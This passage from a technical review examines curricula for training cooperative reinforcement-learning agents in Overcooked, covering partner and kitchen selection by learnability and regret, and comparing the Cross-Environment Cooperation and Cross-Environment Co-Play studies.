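(These averages come from the three columns. The paper prints slightly different ones, including 58.9 for the joint method.)

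The score looks more useful here than when it was used to select partners alone. If the random partners came from the same generator, selection raised the average by about 8 points, with a standard error of at most about 3 for that difference, based on six runs per method. Many randomly drawn kitchens are useless for training, so a filter has more to remove. Performance in Forced Coordination remained poor, at less than one soup per game.

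### Why the joint score favours pairs that almost always fail

Dividing by the squared average does more than adjust for the size of the kitchen. Suppose a pair earns R with probability p and nothing otherwise. The average return is pR and the variance is R² × p(1 − p), so

score = R² × p(1 − p) / (pR)² = (1 − p)/p.

R cancels out, as intended. But plain variance is highest at p = 0.5, while (1 − p)/p keeps growing as p approaches zero. The last two columns of this table give the chances of no success and of exactly one success in ten trial games:

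| Success rate p | Variance, with R = 1 | Joint score | No success in ten | One success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 4 | 11% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 9 | 35% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 99 | 90% | 9% |

A score based on ten games can be at most 9, for a pair with exactly one success, so it can't reach 99. A pair that succeeds in 1% of games has a 9% chance of getting this top score, compared with 1% for a pair that succeeds in half of its games. The buffer can therefore fill with pairs that happened to succeed once.

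The preference for low returns is just as strong when a game can end with several soups. If a pair earns 100 or 200 with equal probability, the variance is 2,500 and the joint score is 0.11. If another pair makes a single soup, worth 20, in one game out of ten, the variance is 36 and the joint score is 9. The partner-only method would choose the first pair, and the joint method the second.

In all-or-nothing games, the joint score is also the student's regret divided by its average return. If R is the best possible return, the student's average return is pR and its regret is R − pR, so the ratio is (1 − p)/p. Dividing the variance by the average return instead of its square would give R(1 − p), the regret itself.

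If every return is zero, the variance and the average are both zero, so the score is 0/0, which is undefined. The published algorithm has no rule for this case. A program that simply does the division gets the value "not a number", which some sorting routines place above all real numbers, and this would put these pairs at the top of the buffer. A common safeguard is to add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the score zero. This keeps impossible pairs out of the buffer, but it also excludes any solvable pair that the student failed ten times in a row, even though a single success would have moved that pair from the lowest score to the highest.

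The joint method still did best in the experiment. Early in training, when a student fails with most pairs, it may have little to learn from except rare successes. But the 2025 paper doesn't compare the joint score with one that peaks at p = 0.5. One such score would be the variance divided by the square of the highest return seen in that kitchen. For all-or-nothing games, this again gives p(1 − p), whatever the value of R.

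### What is lost without a minimax objective

Selecting by learnability lacks the worst-case guarantee that selecting by exact regret gives at equilibrium. Suppose a perfect player always succeeds with either of two pairs. A student that succeeds 90% of the time with each pair has a largest regret of 0.1 and a learnability of 0.09 on both. A student that always succeeds with the first pair and always fails with the second has a largest regret of 1, but its learnability is zero on both, so a teacher selecting by learnability has no reason to choose the second pair.

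In practice the loss is smaller than this suggests, because the guarantee depends on regret estimates that are often wrong. Maximum Monte Carlo would also give the failed pair a score of about zero. Learnability also has an advantage on levels with irreducible regret, at least if the student fails there every time, because it would not keep returning to them as a regret-maximising teacher does. In the single-robot experiments of Rutherford and colleagues, the learnability method did better on its own worst levels than the methods that tried to maximise regret did on theirs. However, those levels came from the random generator, not from an adversary looking for failures.

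Selecting only for low return is a poor substitute for scoring by how much can be learned. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues chose the partners and levels with the lowest average return in preliminary runs, the partners became almost entirely random, the kitchens were unsolvable, and learning stalled. A similar rule worked for You and colleagues, but it chose from a much more limited set of partners and kitchens.

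Other researchers keep a worst-case objective over partners, as Wang and colleagues do in ROTATE. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* trains the student for the least favourable weighting of its partners, and reports more robust agents than self-play, fictitious play or best-response training in tests that included cooperative cooking games. When an agent must cope with a known list of partners, this objective is a better fit than learnability, because training can't drop a partner with whom the student always fails.

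A minimax objective would help Unsupervised Partner Design less in its current form, because the guarantee would cover only partners that mix the student's moves with random ones. These are very unlikely to include a skilled partner with a different convention.

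## Varied levels or varied partners: the experiments of 2025 and 2026

A curriculum over partners needs a supply of partners and a rule for choosing among them, and both can take a lot of computation. The curriculum would be unnecessary if a student that had trained on enough different levels could work with unfamiliar partners. Two studies of cooperative games have tested whether it can. Both choose levels by domain randomisation, without estimating regret, and they reach different conclusions about partners.

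*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) had already measured the effects of varied levels and varied co-players separately in four grid games. In every game, agents that trained on more levels did better on 100 unseen ones, and the gap in performance between training levels and unseen levels almost closed at around 1,000 training levels. Larger populations of co-players helped in Overcooked and Capture the Flag, but in an apple-harvesting game and a traffic game, agents from populations of eight did no better than agents trained by self-play. The level experiments used populations of one, and the population experiments used a single training level, so the results don't show whether one kind of variety makes the other redundant.

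### Many kitchens, one partner

Jha and colleagues, in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried to replace partner variety with level variety. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, is self-play on random levels. The student maximises the average of V(π, π, θ) over levels θ, so its partner is always its own copy. For Overcooked, the generator makes a kitchen like this:

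1. Pick one of the five standard layouts at random and remove everything except the walls and the floor.
2. Put a pot, an onion pile, a plate pile and a delivery point in places the cooks can reach.
3. Add more objects of each kind along the remaining walls.
4. Place the two cooks at random. If a counter divides the kitchen, put one cook on each side.
5. Rotate the kitchen by 90 degrees with a probability of one half, and add walls around it to fill a 9 × 9 grid.
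6. If the objects are in the same places as in one of the test layouts, start again.

This gives up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. The program runs up to 10 million steps a minute, so a training run of 3 billion steps could take as little as five hours.

Step 6 keeps the standard layouts out of training, but the student has already cooked in rooms with the same walls, so only the arrangement of the objects is new. The other test set, 100 generated kitchens, comes from the same generator as the training kitchens. Neither set tests how the student would do with an unfamiliar floor plan.

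Jha and colleagues first tried the method in a simpler game. Two agents start on opposite sides of a small grid with two green squares. Each step costs a point, and the agents earn 3 points whenever they stand on different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents, so which agent takes which square is a matter of convention. A perfect pair reaches the squares in three steps and gains a net 2 points in each of the remaining 97, for a normalised reward of 0.955.

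Agents trained with random positions scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on the fixed grid, which they had never seen, and 0.966 on 100 new grids. Ordinary self-play agents did badly with unfamiliar partners even on the grid they had trained on. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains agents with a stored population of partners, did better on that grid but failed when the squares moved.

Random positions probably help because they usually break the tie. If each agent is closer to a different square, each can go to its nearer square without a convention, and agents from separate training runs can all learn this. If a tie remains, the student can watch what its partner does first. This may be why memory matters so much in the game. Agents without a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, never earned a positive reward.

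Level variety still did best, but by a smaller margin, in a version with a second pair of squares, coloured pink, where the agents could earn the reward on either pair. With strangers on the fixed grid, Cross-Environment Cooperation scored 0.40, compared with 0.25 for the population method and 0.08 for self-play. On new grids it scored 0.45, and the other two scored almost nothing. The agents now also had to agree on a colour, and moving the squares around doesn't always make one colour the obvious choice.

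### The Overcooked results

Jha and colleagues trained six agents per method in Overcooked. The agents from Cross-Environment Cooperation did best in cross-play, with an average of 130.5, although they had never seen the standard layouts and the other methods had trained directly on each one. On the 100 generated kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T earned nothing.

High cross-play scores could also mean that all six agents happened to learn the same convention, such as always walking clockwise. The researchers therefore also paired agents from different methods, and those from Cross-Environment Cooperation still did well. Training these agents for another 100 million steps of self-play on one standard layout improved their results there but made them worse in the generated kitchens.

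Random levels with self-play did much worse in the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, earning almost no reward on the standard layouts. Its random kitchens were often unsolvable and didn't reuse the walls of the test layouts, and training was less than a seventh as long. The quality of the level generator may therefore matter as much as varying the levels.

Eighty people then played with the agents, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. With people, Cross-Environment Cooperation agents scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play agents but lower than E3T agents, which had trained on these layouts. Participants nevertheless found the Cross-Environment Cooperation agents the most adaptable, the most consistent and the least frustrating, and these agents collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to people will also go along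 with a poor strategy and so score lower.

They explain the success with unfamiliar partners by arguing that varied levels teach general norms of cooperation, such as keeping out of the other cook's way. They also compared where the agents went in Counter Circuit. Two self-play agents had learned fixed routes in opposite directions, and each used at most one pot. An agent trained with Cross-Environment Cooperation moved around the whole kitchen and spent most of its time near the pots, the ingredients and the delivery point.

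A student that has simply seen more situations, like the agents that Gessler and colleagues trained from varied starting states, might behave the same way. The collision counts fit the idea of norms, but an agent could also learn to step aside from often meeting a partner coming the other way. One could compare the two methods directly, with the same amount of training and the same human partners.

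### Adding a partly random partner

Jha and colleagues also tried to combine the two kinds of variety. Their student trained in random kitchens with an E3T partner, a copy of the student that made half of its moves at random, instead of partners from a stored population. The average on the standard layouts fell from 130.5 to 28.2. On the generated kitchens, the combination averaged 58.1, better than the 41.7 of the agents with extra training on one layout. During training, the student earned about half as much as the version without random moves.

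They attribute this to noise and suggest that the combination needs larger networks and longer training. A partner like this is hard to predict. With six possible actions, even a perfect model of the student's own policy would predict the partner's next move correctly at most 58% of the time (1/2 + 1/12).

But partly random partners don't always hurt when the levels vary. In the small kitchens of Ruhdorfer and colleagues, training with such partners doubled the average return with new ones. The failed attempt is therefore weak evidence about partner variety in general, and even weaker evidence about partners that play consistently.

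### Many kitchens and a frozen population

Zhang and colleagues used consistent partners. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train several agents separately by self-play on random levels, exactly as in Cross-Environment Cooperation. Save a copy of each early, midway and late in training.
2. Freeze the copies. Train a new student with a random copy on a random level in each episode.

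In the main experiment, six agents at three stages gave 18 partners. The copies have the same role as in Fictitious Co-Play, but here every partner has learned to cook in many kitchens. The student maximises

the average of V(π, π′, θ) over random levels θ and random partners π′.

The two studies have a lot in common, including two of their researchers (Yancheng Liang and Natasha Jaques):

| | Cross-Environment Cooperation | Cross-Environment Co-Play |
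|---|---|---|
| Training partner | A copy of the current student | One of 18 frozen policies |
| Overcooked levels | Random, with walls from the standard layouts | The same generator |
| Training steps | 3 billion | 3 billion for the student and for each of the six partner agents |
| Prediction of the next state | No | Yes |
| People in the user study | 80 | 73 |

### Why predicting the next state involves the partner

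The student in Cross-Environment Co-Play has a second task during training. A recurrent network condenses everything the student has seen in the episode into a list of numbers, z. One part of the network uses z to choose the student's action, a. Another uses z and a to predict the next state, s′. The prediction loss is the average of

−log p(s′ | z, a),

where p is the probability the student gave to the state that actually followed. Training maximises the average return minus λ times this loss, with λ set to 1,000.

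The next state depends on the student's action, the partner's action and the rules of the kitchen. The student chooses its own action, and the rules are the same in every episode, so once it has learned the rules, it mainly has to predict the partner's action.

Suppose a partner is holding an onion in front of a pot. Half the partners in the population drop the onion in with 90% probability, and the other half with 10% probability. A student that can't tell them apart can do no better than predict 50%, and its average loss is 0.69. If it can tell from earlier moves which kind of partner it has, it can predict 90% or 10%, and its average loss falls to 0.33. Minimizing the loss therefore trains the student to store information about its partner in z, which the part that chooses actions can also use.

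This doesn't guarantee better play, because the student may learn to predict things that don't affect what it should do. Kamal Ndousse and colleagues introduced the idea in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) to help novices learn from experts around them. In the experiments of *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), a similar loss didn't help agents learning from scratch without experts, and in almost all cases they did worse with it, even though their predictions were roughly right.

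Agents can also learn about their partners without a prediction loss. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents in Overcooked with partners that were fast at some jobs and slow at others. A linear classifier could recover a partner's speed from the agent's memory, but the memory contained much less information about the partner when the agent couldn't tell it which job to do. Agents can't assign jobs to their partners in the ordinary game, which may be why an explicit prediction task is useful there.

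### What the population added

Zhang and colleagues first compared the methods in a foraging game. Two agents move around a grid with two goals and earn a reward only when both stay on the same one. The researchers held out some goal positions and partners for testing. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play, which had trained with fixed goals, failed when the goals moved. Cross-Environment Cooperation worked with new positions but not with new partners. When both were new, it earned about half as much as Cross-Environment Co-Play.

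The Overcooked experiments added three single-layout methods to the comparison: MEP, CoMeDi and the newer PACE, which rewards the student for identifying its partner. Cross-Environment Co-Play had the highest average cross-play return on the five standard layouts, although, unlike its competitors, it had not trained on them. It also beat Cross-Environment Cooperation on 100 generated kitchens, where the single-layout methods failed, and again ranked first when paired with human proxies.

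The 73 human participants each played one game of 200 steps with each of six methods, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Cross-Environment Co-Play earned significantly more than every other method. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. The comparison did not include E3T, which would have been the most informative rival because it had earned more with people than Cross-Environment Cooperation did in the earlier study.

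The partners still formed conventions despite self-play on varied levels. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the partners' action probabilities differed in the same state (zero means identical behaviour). The average over the five layouts was 0.299, almost the same as the 0.309 of a Fictitious Co-Play population. In Coordination Ring it was lower, at 0.245 against 0.384, so the varied levels may have made the agents' habits more similar there. However, this measure counts every difference in actions, including ones that a partner would hardly notice.

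The student also adapted to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the student held an onion, the upper pot needed one more, and the nearer pot on the right needed two. With a well-trained partner, the student tended to use the nearer pot and leave the last onion to the partner, but with a poorly trained one it more often went to the upper pot so that at least one soup would start cooking. On all five layouts, the student's actions depended on the partner's training stage more than chance would explain.

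This is good evidence that the student recognises skill, but not that it recognises conventions. Zhang and colleagues themselves say the network has learned broad skill level rather than a particular partner's intentions.

### Which part of the method helped?

When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction loss, cross-play returns dropped clearly throughout training, so the population alone doesn't explain the result. But they didn't test the opposite case, self-play on varied levels with the prediction loss. If that version matched the full method, the population would be unnecessary.

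There is reason to expect that it wouldn't, because a student partnered with a copy of itself can learn to predict the next state without learning to tell partners apart. The student would still get better at representing the kitchen, and this alone might improve its play.

Computation could also be part of the explanation. Training six partner agents and one student takes 21 billion steps in total, compared with 3 billion for a single agent from Cross-Environment Cooperation. Jha and colleagues report that their agents were still improving when training stopped. A fairer comparison would train the self-play agent for all 21 billion steps, although extra practice with a copy of itself might also strengthen its conventions.

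### Why do the two studies disagree?

Both studies found that self-play agents trained in varied kitchens beat several population methods that had trained on the test layout itself. Their results differ on whether adding varied partners helps. With varied partners, Jha and colleagues' agents lost most of their return on the standard layouts, while Zhang and colleagues' agents did better than self-play agents in every test.

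The most obvious difference is the kind of partner. A frozen agent behaves much the same way for a whole episode, so the student can watch it and then adapt. But much of what an E3T partner does in one step doesn't help the student predict the next. A good test would be to train Zhang and colleagues' network with E3T partners and see whether it still fails.

Larger networks probably don't explain the difference. The published layer sizes are nearly identical, and both networks have a recurrent layer of 256 units, so the student could learn from varied kitchens and varied partners without a bigger network. However, Jha and colleagues used a different network for their E3T agents than for their other agents. If the combined agents also used it, its design may have contributed to their failure.

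The prediction loss may also have made the combination easier to learn, since the return fell without it. But E3T already trains part of its network to predict the partner's next action, so prediction itself can't have been the only thing missing.

The choice of game also matters, particularly for how much self-play can achieve on its own. In the grid game with two green squares, moving the squares usually gives each agent a different nearest one. In the foraging game, both agents have to choose the same goal. If each is closer to a different one, going to the nearer goal fails, and they need some other rule, such as always choosing the upper goal, even when the positions change. This is probably why Cross-Environment Cooperation did well with strangers in the grid game but lost about half of the possible gain in the foraging game, and it would also explain the weaker results with pink and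 green squares.

The standard Overcooked layouts seem to lie somewhere in between. Gessler and colleagues designed harder ones in which, for example, only one cook can see which soup to make. Agents trained by self-play invent signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter, that unfamiliar partners don't understand. In the four layouts where the cooks had to establish a signal or share the recipe by pressing a button that carries a penalty, agents trained from varied states averaged between −55 and −12 with unfamiliar partners, while Fictitious Co-Play averaged between 6 and 46. In two further layouts, where a cook can work out the recipe from what its partner puts in the pot, agents trained from varied states did better, averaging 112 and 60, compared with 1 and 13 for Fictitious Co-Play.

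Scores varied widely between pairs, and varying the starting states is not the same as varying the kitchens. Still, the results suggest that partner variety is more useful where success depends on an arbitrary signal, and situation variety where the right action is clear from the kitchen. Zhang and colleagues name these layouts as a possible next test for their method.

The two kinds of variety also overlap. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) creates different partners by changing the game. It penalises policies for entering a chosen set of states, much as if part of the kitchen were closed, and each set pushes the partner towards a different way of working. The student then trains with these partners. Varying the levels while training a population, as Zhang and colleagues do, may therefore change the range of partners too.

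### Would choosing the pairs help?

Neither study tests whether a teacher could improve on random pairing. The student in Cross-Environment Co-Play meets its 18 partners on random levels throughout training, even when it has already mastered that combination of level and partner or the partner is an early copy that can hardly cook. Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that scoring kitchens and partners together helped, but their partners were partly random versions of the student. Separately trained partners with their own conventions could give a teacher more to choose from, or they could make the scores less reliable.

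The choice also depends on the supply of partners. Zhang and colleagues think their results were limited mainly by too little variety in both partners and levels. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a generative model on recorded games from a stored population of partners. The model produces new partners, including ones that fall between those in the population, and students trained with them did better with people. These students trained on one layout at a time, so the method still needs to be tested with varied levels.

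Frozen partners would make it possible to find a lower bound on regret without training a new best response for every pair, although measuring it takes extra games. The student could always copy its partner's policy, so the best possible return with a partner on a level is at least what that partner earns with a copy of itself. If a late-stage partner earns 160 with its own copy in some kitchen and 60 with the student, the student's regret there is at least 100. For an early copy of a partner, the comparison return could come from pairing it with the late version of the same agent.

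An experiment could then keep the partners, the kitchen generator, the network and the prediction loss the same, and vary only whether the teacher draws pairs at random, by learnability or by this estimate of regret. The games spent on scoring should count towards each method's budget, because random pairing needs none.
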